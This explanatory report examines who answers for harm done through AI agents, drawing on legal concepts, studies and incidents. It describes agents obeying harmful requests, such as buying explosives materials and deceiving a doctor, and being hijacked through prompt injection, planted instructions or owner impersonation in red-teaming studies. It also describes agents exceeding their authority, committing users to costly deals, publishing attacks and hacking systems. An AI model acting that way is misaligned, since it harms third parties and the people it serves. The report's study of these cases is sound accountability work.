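# Misuse of AI agents by users, designers, manufacturers and regulators, and who is accountable

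## Who are the parties to an AI agent, and what counts as misuse?

An AI agent is a computer system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps towards it, and acts through software tools, online accounts or payments without a person approving each step. Companies sell agents that fill in web forms, place orders, write and run code, and handle routine work in sales and personnel departments. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that 24 had appeared or gained major agentic features in the previous two years.

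An AI agent can harm people who never agreed to deal with it, and more than one party usually contributes to the harm. Someone gave the agent an instruction. A business may have connected the agent to its bank account, using a product that one company designed and another sold, under rules that a public authority wrote or failed to write. This report defines misuse broadly, as using, designing, selling or regulating an agent in a way that is wrongful or careless towards the people it affects. Deciding who is accountable requires defining a few terms first, because engineers and lawyers use them differently.

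### What separates an agent from a chatbot

When a person asks a chatbot a question, a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of writing how to continue and answer text) produces a reply, and the person decides what to do with it. An agent usually contains the same kind of model plus ordinary software called scaffolding. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the scaffolding prompts the model for an action, converts the output into a command for a web browser or some other tool, and repeats this until the system reaches the goal or gets stuck. In the paper's example, a chatbot can suggest hacking tactics and write fragments of code, but a human has to put them into practice, whereas an agent could carry out a whole intrusion from one high-level instruction without waiting for a human to act.

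Nobody has found a sharp line between the two, and Toner and colleagues do not look for one. They treat a system as more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more directly it acts. Staufer and colleagues needed a threshold, since an index has to leave some products out. They required that an agent do most of a task independently, that it reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, that it be able to change things on a computer and pick its own tools, and that it cope with vague requests. (They add that words like "choose" are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like will.)

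The most useful distinction for questions of blame is the one that Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) draw in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* between "goal autonomy" and "solution autonomy". The human user keeps goal autonomy, the power to decide what the agent is for. The agent has solution autonomy, the power to choose the means, revise them as information comes in, and recruit other AI systems to help. A user's instruction therefore no longer describes what will happen. The same is true of an instruction to an employee, and employers have always answered for their employees. Reed and colleagues think agents are different, however, because an agent may confuse correlation with causation, tolerate risks that its user would not, and give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true.

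Products also differ in how much they allow a person to intervene. At the end of 2025, according to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser ran a task to the end once a user had started it. The same chat window may both answer questions and act on live websites, so a user may not realise that a request has triggered actions.

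In the 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Each party can blame the others, because each could have reduced the risk. The company behind the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have chosen not to let the agent make purchases, and even the airline could have required human consent.

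### The chain of parties

The designer decides how an agent works, how to train and test it, and what it may do by default. The manufacturer puts the finished agent, or a component of one, on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the agent in its own activities, among its staff or customers. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a governance framework for such organisations in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The user gives the agent its goal. An affected third party feels the effects of the agent's action but had no part in producing it. The regulator is a public body with power to set or enforce rules for agents, and it is also a deployer when it runs agents of its own.

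These are all roles, and one company often fills several. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that an outside firm builds on OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI developed the model and runs the infrastructure that connects it to tools. The outside firm writes the standing instructions and the interface, and a customer tells the assistant which meetings to arrange. OpenAI therefore has two roles, developing the model and deploying the system, and shares the second with the outside firm. If that firm had trained the model further on its own data, it would share the first role too.

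An AI agent is usually the work of more than one company. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index ran on one of three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, though many different companies sold them. Businesses use one such product, HubSpot's Breeze, to build their own office agents. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product because HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will run an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Reed and colleagues find the same division of knowledge along the whole supply chain. Developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how others will use the models. The firms in the middle, often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know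 about failures that developers or intermediate firms have already seen.

The names for these roles are confusing, "deployer" most of all. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes (European Commission, *Article 3*). Shavit and colleagues and Reed and colleagues instead use the term for a party that builds a product out of somebody else's model. A bank that buys a ready-made agent to deal with its customers is therefore a deployer under the Act but a user in Reed and colleagues' terms, as they point out.

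| Role | Name here | EU AI Act | Shavit and colleagues | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes and trains the model | Designer | Provider, if it also supplies the model under its own name | Model developer | Developer |
| Turns a model into a product and sells it | Manufacturer (and designer of the product) | Provider | System deployer | Deployer |
| Puts a ready-made agent to work in an organisation | Deployer | Deployer | User | Professional user |
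| Gives the agent its goal | User | No separate term in Article 3 | User | User |
| Feels the effects | Affected third party | Affected person | Third party | Recipient |

Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A company that hires contractors to build an agent and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider. The Act's widest term, "operator", also includes importers, distributors, authorised representatives and product manufacturers; *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six categories of actor. This report uses "deployer" as the Act does, but splits "provider" into "designer" and "manufacturer", because building an agent badly and selling it dishonestly are separate wrongs, even when the same company commits both.

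### What counts as misuse

Writers on AI safety often reserve "misuse" for users with bad intentions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the word when a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) refers to malicious use and also makes intent the test. This narrow definition suits Shah and colleagues because they want to sort risks by the defence each requires, and vetting customers and monitoring their requests is a sensible defence against hostile users but irrelevant to honest ones. As a guide to who should answer for harm, however, the definition is one-sided, because only users can commit misuse under it, however recklessly a firm designs or sells an agent.

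Older research on automation spreads the fault more widely. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, two researchers who studied how people work with automated machinery, distinguished between its use, misuse and disuse. *Use* means that operators choose when to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* means that they rely on it too much, so they stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* means that they neglect automation that would have helped, commonly because an alarm keeps going off for nothing. Designers often cause this problem by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of real faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal cases. If one case in a thousand is a real fault, the alarm will still give about ten false warnings for every true one, and operators will learn to ignore it.

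Parasuraman and Riley use their fourth term, *abuse*, for cases where designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. They add that such abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse, which is the most valuable part of their scheme for agents. An employee who approves an agent's orders without reading them has over-relied on it. But if her manager gave her 600 orders to approve in an eight-hour day, she had less than a minute for each, and the over-reliance was built into her job. The broad sense of misuse adopted here includes her manager's carelessness and any carelessness of her own. It also includes deliberate harm, which Shavit and colleagues, confusingly, call "abuse". It mostly excludes disuse, except where the neglected thing is a safeguard.

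European law also recognises *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The AI Act, in the European Commission's text, defines this as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but can result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, AI or not. The definition does not mention bad intent, so it can cover a tired clerk who pastes the wrong file into an agent as easily as a thief. The Act bases some of its duties for providers on this concept, so in practice makers have to consider predictable human weakness.

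Whether a use counts as misuse depends on the agent's intended purpose, which the provider defines. Under the Act, the provider does this in its instructions for use and technical documentation, but also in its promotional and sales materials. A company that advertises its agent for every purpose will therefore find it hard to argue that a customer misused it. The test is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, because few uses are clearly outside their purpose.

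The reference to other systems also matters because agents read web pages and messages written by strangers. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found ways to hide instructions in a web page so that the Comet browser would follow them as commands, a technique known as prompt injection. After such reports, a maker of browser agents would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen hostile web pages.

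### Malfunctions and harms that nobody requested

Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Shah and colleagues divide harm without a malicious user into three categories. In a *mistake*, the system does not know that its action will cause harm, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use "knowing" very broadly. *Structural* harms arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing the behaviour of any single one would not have prevented them. They concede that the categories overlap and do not cover everything.

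The term "malfunction" describes a system, while "misuse" is a judgement on the conduct of a person or organisation, and both can apply to the same event. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) recalls the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew, whose job was to notice, failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Calling the grounding only a malfunction would excuse the crew, and calling it only over-reliance would excuse whoever supplied the navigation system.

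Agents can also do harm that no one asked for. Reed and colleagues list several ways this can happen: an agent may enlist an untrustworthy assistant, put its user's aims above the interests of that user's customers, or break through a restriction that blocks its goal. As an example of the last, they cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform by itself. Whether such an event involves misuse depends on what the humans did beforehand. If a designer skipped an obvious test, or a deployer gave the agent powers that the task did not need, somebody was careless. If everyone took proper care, there was harm but no misuse, and it is an open question whether anyone is responsible, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap.

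Some cases are hard to classify as misuse. For example, a user might tell an agent to get a supplier's price down "whatever it takes", and the agent might then threaten to post many false reviews of the supplier. The user did not request a threat, but he did remove the limits that would have ruled one out, and it seems fair to ask what he expected the agent to do with that instruction.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

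A party is *responsible* for an outcome if others can fairly attribute it to that party, morally or causally. Responsibility in this sense can exist without any institution, so a designer who cut corners is responsible for the result even if nobody finds out.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens complained that the word *accountability* had become a "dustbin" for good intentions. He defined it more strictly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Consequences include fines, criminal penalties, forced resignation and a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example,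 typically exposes a failing and leaves parliament to apply the pressure. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, not that they follow in a given case.

Under this definition, openness alone does not make a company accountable, because it can publish documents without having to answer questions about them. For example, Staufer and colleagues sent companies their findings for the agent index and allowed four weeks for corrections. Just under a quarter of the companies responded in any form, and they gave substantive comments on only four of the thirty agents. The researchers could ask questions and publish a judgement, but the companies had no obligation to reply, which Bovens's test requires.

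An AI system could not be the actor, at least not on its own. Bovens has individuals and organisations in mind, and Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one "human entity", a person or a company, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Otherwise, they argue, no one has an incentive to take precautions. They also warn that a party may be held accountable for something it could not reasonably have prevented.

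*Liability* is a narrower term still, meaning a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Someone can be liable without being to blame, because some rules impose strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Someone who behaved badly may also not be liable, either because they broke no legal duty or because the victim cannot prove what happened.

### One purchasing agent, four wrongs

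Suppose a company sells a purchasing agent that monitors a customer's inventory, compares offers, places orders and pays for them. A small firm that makes cardboard boxes receives some of those orders. The box-maker never chose to deal with an agent and may not know that it is dealing with one. Staufer and colleagues studied thirty agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is at work. The box-maker could lose money in at least four ways, and a different party would be mainly at fault in each.

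Suppose a user poses as the buyer for a well-known retailer. He has the agent order boxes on credit and send them to a rented warehouse, then sells them and disappears. The agent worked perfectly, and the user is responsible. This is misuse even in the narrow sense used by Shah and colleagues, and the case would naturally go to a criminal court. The company that sold the agent may also be at fault for not checking who he was, but that would not make him less guilty.

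Suppose instead that the user is honest and asks the agent to make sure the shop does not run out of boxes before Christmas. The agent misreads a stock file and orders 400,000 boxes when 4,000 would have been enough. The designer set no limit on payments and no approval step, so a large deposit goes through at once. The box-maker buys cardboard and hires staff, but the shop cannot pay the balance. The misreading was a malfunction, but the designer's decision to set no limit was careless, given that some agents already on sale stop for approval before a payment. If the shop could have set a limit itself and did not, it shares the responsibility as deployer.

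In another version, the designer has done the job properly and included a spending cap and an approval screen. But the manufacturer's advertisements promise purchasing that needs no supervision, so the shop switches the approvals off. For three weeks the agent places orders and cancels them whenever a cheaper offer appears, after the box-maker has already cut the cardboard. Parasuraman and Riley would say that the shop's staff over-relied on the automation. However, the AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes advertisements, so the manufacturer can hardly claim that it didn't intend the unsupervised use that caused the damage.

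Finally, a public agency that polices late deliveries under government contracts adapts the same product to issue penalties. The agent mistakes order dates for delivery dates and fines the box-maker forty times for goods that arrived on time. No official reviews the notices. The agency is both a regulator and a deployer, since the Act's definition of a deployer includes public authorities. Its managers have committed what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, because they automated a function without giving any human a real part in it. The manufacturer may object that it never intended a purchasing tool to issue penalties, but its responsibility will depend on whether it should have foreseen this use. The box-maker cannot escape the agency's fines the way it could stop trading with a bad customer. Its remedy is to contest the forty penalties before a forum with authority over the agency, such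 as a court or an ombudsman.

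## When someone uses an agent to do harm, who answers for it?

A swindler commits fraud if he has an agent order boxes he never means to pay for, just as he would if he phoned the box-maker himself. Deliberate misuse is in principle the easiest kind to judge, because the law has long dealt with people who do wrong through tools, animals or unsuspecting messengers. But the culprit may be hard to identify or prosecute, because he works for a foreign intelligence service or hides behind someone else's account. His victims may then try to hold responsible the company that made the agent, or the business that left one unguarded.

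### Espionage through a coding agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that intruders were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. It attributed the operation to a group working for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The agent did 80–90% of the tactical work without help. In one typical sequence it worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

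Those few minutes matter most for judging guilt because, although people did little of the work, they made nearly every decision a court would ask about. They picked the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. The spies had to check what the agent told them, because it sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Only Anthropic holds the full records of what its agent did, so outsiders cannot easily test the 80–90% figure. A company in that position has some reason both to play down such an episode and to advertise how capable its product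 is.

The gravest espionage case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involves Russian-speaking operators. The evidence fits public reports linking them to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and arms companies. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. They used AI at every stage, and the human operator of the deceptive email campaign mainly stepped in to adjust the automated routines.

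People outside intelligence services can now work this way too. Two members of another group in the same report were undergraduates at a Chinese university. A suspected affiliate of the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, using agents for nearly all the work.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. That figure covers only what one company caught, which may be a small part of what happened. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that harm from AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how often it occurs is scarce.

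### Why it is easier to cheat through a machine

Using a machine might help some people overcome scruples that would not stop a spy. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a standard game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. A participant sees a die roll, reports the result, and receives one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six cents. Participants can therefore earn more by reporting a higher number than the die showed. In the first experiment, 597 Americans went through ten rolls, some reporting for themselves and others instructing a simple program to report for them.

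| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| By rule | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By example | Chose one of three sets of past reports from which the machine would learn | About 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

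A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate at all, gave almost the same results among those who did.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Writing a rule that turns every two into a six means writing down a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid that and tell himself that the machine worked out the rest. The 15% figure depends on a strict definition that counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Some participants may not have thought of a middle setting as an instruction to lie, but that failure to see it as lying is close to what Köbis and colleagues are warning about.

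They then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary English for human helpers and for language models. In the die game, people did not ask machines to cheat noticeably more often than they asked humans, but the machines complied more often. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for complete cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a second game, where participants could hide earnings from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, the models carried out about 60% of requests to do so. Human helpers complied with only about 25–40% of requests to cheat across the two games, although they earned more by complying. Employees who refuse to falsify accounts are a safeguard, though most firms never think of them that way, and a firm that replaces them with agents may lose that safeguard.

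A laboratory game cannot show how much fraud agents will cause. The sums were a few cents, nobody risked prison or dismissal, and the participants had no colleagues to collude with or to report them. A sales manager with a large bonus at stake might cheat more than the participants did, or might cheat less for fear of an investigation. The models are also old by now, though the finding about vague goals depends less on them, since the machine behind the dial was only a few lines of arithmetic.

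### How often newer agents obey harmful requests

In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of real phones with real commercial apps and asked them in plain language to carry out harmful tasks, such as harassing a named person, posting scams or buying dangerous materials. Five models each attempted fifty tasks and completed 68.8% of them on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43, and a small, openly available model completed 39. The small model took an average of 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 for a human. In a separate run, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 deceived an online doctor, obtained a prescription and paid for an ingredient of a highly toxic substance.

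These rates should be read carefully, because Sun and colleagues define misuse as anything whose outcome breaks the Chinese regulations they collected. Their categories include flaunting wealth and promoting views against marriage, which many other countries would not punish. But two commercial models also bought and paid for materials for explosives without ever refusing, which would be alarming in any country.

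An agent may also recognise that a request is harmful and carry it out anyway. When Sun and colleagues asked one open model to judge the instructions, it identified 68.8% of them as harmful, yet it executed almost all of them when they arrived as tasks. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction. Giving models tools raised the average rate at which they failed to refuse harmful requests from 22.1% to 26.3% for commercial models, and from 40.7% to 47.7% for openly released ones. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models made at least one tool call on between 11% and 59% of harmful requests. The model with the lowest rate also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for another model, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe, so its low rate was not a sign of particular care.

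*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) included newer models but studied users who meant no harm. It gave agents office tasks with a hidden danger, such as booking a hot tub for a client whose file says she is pregnant and must avoid very warm water. When the agents had to combine facts from separate screens, general-purpose open and flagship models went ahead in 17.5–91.6% of runs, compared with 1.1–22% when the user's instruction stated the danger. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol and the other proprietary models went ahead in at most 3.6% of runs even without that warning, although in several configurations this was partly because they also failed to finish much of their harmless work.

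So agents can heed a danger when it is stated plainly, which makes it harder to attribute the obedience that Sun and colleagues found to simple inability. But the two sets of tasks are not really comparable, because a threat to a named person's health is probably easier for a model to recognise than the harm in a fake review.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

A serious offence normally requires both an act and a guilty state of mind. An AI agent cannot have a guilty mind, and Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that it also has no legal personality, so a court cannot convict it as an offender or as an accomplice. Under the old English law principle of *innocent agency*, a man who sends an unsuspecting child to collect stolen goods, or hands a nurse poison labelled as medicine, commits the crime himself. Someone who commits a crime through software has even less basis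 for blaming the intermediary, because software is not a person.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence if they cause a computer to perform any function, intending to gain access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer or file in mind. A spy who tells an agent to find a way into a ministry's computers, and lets it choose the machine and the method, therefore has the intent the offence requires.

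The prosecution must still connect a particular person to the instruction and the instruction to the harm, and must prove what that person knew or intended. A detailed order to steal is strong evidence of intent, if investigators can recover it, but an order to "maximise profit" is not. Vague instructions like those given with the dial in the Köbis experiment make cheating more comfortable, and they also make intent harder to prove. Some offences require only *recklessness*, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A user who had watched his agent defraud customers and then told it to carry on could hardly deny knowing the risk. Köbis and colleagues note that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people. An agent's logs can record what the user saw and when, whereas most informal conversations leave no such record.

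Krook describes online platforms where an agent can also pay someone to deliver a parcel or take a photograph without that person knowing the purpose. A courier who knows nothing of the plan is probably innocent, but one who knowingly helps may be guilty as an accomplice. Under UK law, that depends on whether the courier encouraged or assisted the crime and intended to do so.

Krook would go further by making it an offence to knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, and by holding users strictly liable when they run risks that are common knowledge. The first proposal is more persuasive, provided it exempts authorised security testing, because deliberately trying to get round a refusal is good evidence of a bad purpose. Strict criminal liability would make convictions easier, but it would also catch users who had taken every sensible precaution.

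### Why offenders are rarely punished

Anthropic's report on the 2025 campaign lists bans, warnings and help for the authorities, but no arrests. Closing an account stops one line of attack but is a slight penalty for espionage. Neither China nor Russia extradites its own citizens, and a government that employs hackers has little reason to prosecute them itself. In Bovens's terms, such offenders are responsible but not accountable, because no forum can make them explain their conduct.

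Identifying the person who misused an agent is hard. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think-tanks for a month using only stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software call a model. The provider's records list such traffic under the customer who owns the key, so the first suspect may be another victim. That customer also pays for the computing.

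Anyone can download an openly released model and run it privately, leaving no provider to watch for abuse or cut off the user. A company can do both when it runs the model on its own servers. Sun and colleagues point out that the user of an open model controls the model, its standing instructions and its output. Of the four open models for which they give refusal rates, three never refused a harmful task and the fourth refused 2.2%. Police can still search the offender's computer, but first they have to find the offender without help from a company's threat-intelligence team.

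### Whether the maker shares the blame

A victim who cannot reach the criminal may sue the agent's maker, arguing that better safeguards would have prevented the crime. This argument depends on the misuse having been foreseeable, and makers have supplied much of the evidence that it was. In November 2025 Anthropic predicted that the techniques it had just described would spread, and by September 2026 it had found them in use by every class of attacker it investigated. A company that has published such findings can hardly claim that the next intrusion was unforeseeable. The AI Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse also supports the victim's argument.

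Makers can raise the traditional defence that somebody else's intentional crime breaks the chain of causation. This argument carries great weight in English criminal law. In *R v Kennedy* (2007) the House of Lords held that a man who prepared a syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when another adult freely chose to inject it and died. A maker whose engineering was only careless also has a defence against a charge of being the hacker's accomplice, because an accomplice must intend to assist the crime. A maker whose safeguards failed is therefore much more likely to face a civil claim than a prosecution.

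In civil cases, another person's crime is less likely to break the chain of causation. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords held that the government could be liable after officers carelessly let young offenders escape from their supervision and damage a yacht. The officers' job was to prevent escapes, and damage to nearby boats was a likely result of failing. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings, but the owners had no reason to expect this and were not liable. A careless defendant can therefore be liable for harm caused by someone else's intentional crime, but does not have to guard against every such crime.

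The company that hosts an agent looks more like the officers than the cinema's owners. It sees the requests, knows that criminals send some of them, and can close their accounts. Yet a safeguard can fail even when nobody was careless. Anthropic adds that the abilities attackers exploit are also valuable for defence, and says that its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the 2025 campaign. A fair inquiry would ask what the maker knew about the weakness, how much a better safeguard would have cost, how much legitimate use it would have prevented, and how quickly the maker acted once warned. By this test, selling materials for explosives in response to a request in ordinary spoken language is a worse failure than being deceived by a well-funded intelligence service.

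A court can judge whether a developer was careless to release a model openly. The developer might argue that it isn't responsible for a crime because it could not close the criminal's account, but it gave up that control on purpose. The victim would still have to show that the release made a difference, which is difficult if other open models could have done the same work. Krook would make developers liable for some public harms without proof of fault, so those victims would not have to show that the release was careless. If both the developer and the criminal are liable, a court must also decide how to divide the loss between them.

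### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, with the help of one of its own AI tools. Constantin (2026) recounts the exchange's incident report in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June an engineer on Binance's digital wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and infected his computer through a coding test in a fake recruitment process. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty wallets, taking 233 million units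 of one cryptocurrency in the first four minutes.

Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blames North Korea for the theft. North Korea denies it. Whoever the thieves were, they are guilty of the theft. Binance did not become a criminal when they hijacked its tool, because it did not intend the theft, so the remaining question is whether it took reasonable care.

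In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element. The poisoned software, the false recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission were all familiar, and none required a model. The press accounts don't make clear how much the tool did by itself, so it may not have been an agent in the full sense. Segal's point still applies to agents, perhaps more strongly, because an agent with wide access is more useful to a thief than a program that can do only one thing.

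In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*, security adviser Anna Collard suggests that investigators ask whether an organisation whose agent exceeded its authority understood what the agent could do, set suitable limits, and acted once the risk became apparent. She is writing about agents that break into systems on their own, as some did during testing in 2026, but the questions apply equally to hijacked agents. Binance could argue that it detected the June infection and responded, while a critic could argue that the infection showed somebody was pursuing the wallet team, and that four months was long enough to narrow the permissions around it. Deciding between them would require knowing what access the AI tool had and why.

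A hijacked agent can also endanger people who never dealt with its owner. In a case from Anthropic's 2026 report, an outsider planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system that made it reveal its access keys. He used the keys against the company and unrelated targets, and a later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The first company was a victim, but it might also have been negligent towards the organisations he attacked next if it had stored valuable keys where instructions from any stranger could expose them.

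Binance's customers were more fortunate than most victims of state-backed hackers because a solvent company could reimburse them. By 3 November, around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance had promised to cover every customer's loss. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that, by the exchange's own account, it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, two days after the theft.

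## Must a user or business answer for what its agent did unasked?

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship deal that would cost Heyneman 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

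*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares this with a case from February 2026. A software maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into a shared program, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had reportedly told it in very brief prompts to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog, and had not read the post before it appeared.

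Neither user seems to have wanted the harm, so these are matters for the civil courts. Good intentions are a weak defence there, since a careless driver has to pay for a dent he didn't mean to cause. But it is much less clear what a careful user of an agent does than what a careful driver does. Heyneman had not asked for a sponsorship, and he was asleep when the agent agreed to one.

### Six agents in a laboratory

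Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a memory it could edit and unrestricted access to the command line. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and messaging accounts. People talked to them by email or on the chat service Discord.

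Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. The company that trained the model had also shaped the agent's behaviour. Everyone else was a "non-owner" with no authority over the agent, but the agents carried out most of the harmless-looking requests that non-owners made. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. Another refused a direct request for a social security number, then disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

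In the case that Shapira and colleagues discuss most, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash told it a made-up password, then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It proposed resetting its email account, the researcher approved, and Ash wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

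A researcher also got Ash to obey by impersonating its owner. When the researcher first took the owner's display name, in a channel where Ash already knew them, Ash checked the account number and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange, accepted the same false name, and deleted the files that held its memory and settings. In another test, two agents told to answer each other's messages kept replying for at least nine days.

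The agents also withstood many attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to alter stored messages, though it was technically able to. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so they do not report failure rates. They had also removed most of the usual limits on the agents, and people prompted most of what the agents did. A business that gave an agent unrestricted command-line access and let strangers send it messages would have trouble convincing a court that it had been careful.

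Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for the lost email setup. They list the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the framework, and the company whose training left the model open to this kind of pressure, but they do not choose among them. Fault is hard to assign partly because a model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, so it cannot reliably tell whose wishes should prevail. The chain of causes is even harder to follow when one agent sets off another.

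The email case is less mysterious legally than they suggest. The agent cannot be a defendant, and several of the other parties may be at fault together. The case would be harder if the owner had followed all the product's instructions and still had no way of knowing how the agent would respond to a stranger's plea.

### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao proposes that courts ask how the step that did the damage related to the user's plan. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans interlock and each adjusts to the other. An agent that breaks a goal into steps and responds to feedback looks like a partner, so users are less careful with it, though Yao does not think software can share an intention with anyone.

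The scheme has three types of interaction, one of which comes in two forms.

| Type of interaction | Legal model | Who mainly answers, according to Yao |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: a person controls every step | Ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning: the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the harmful step |
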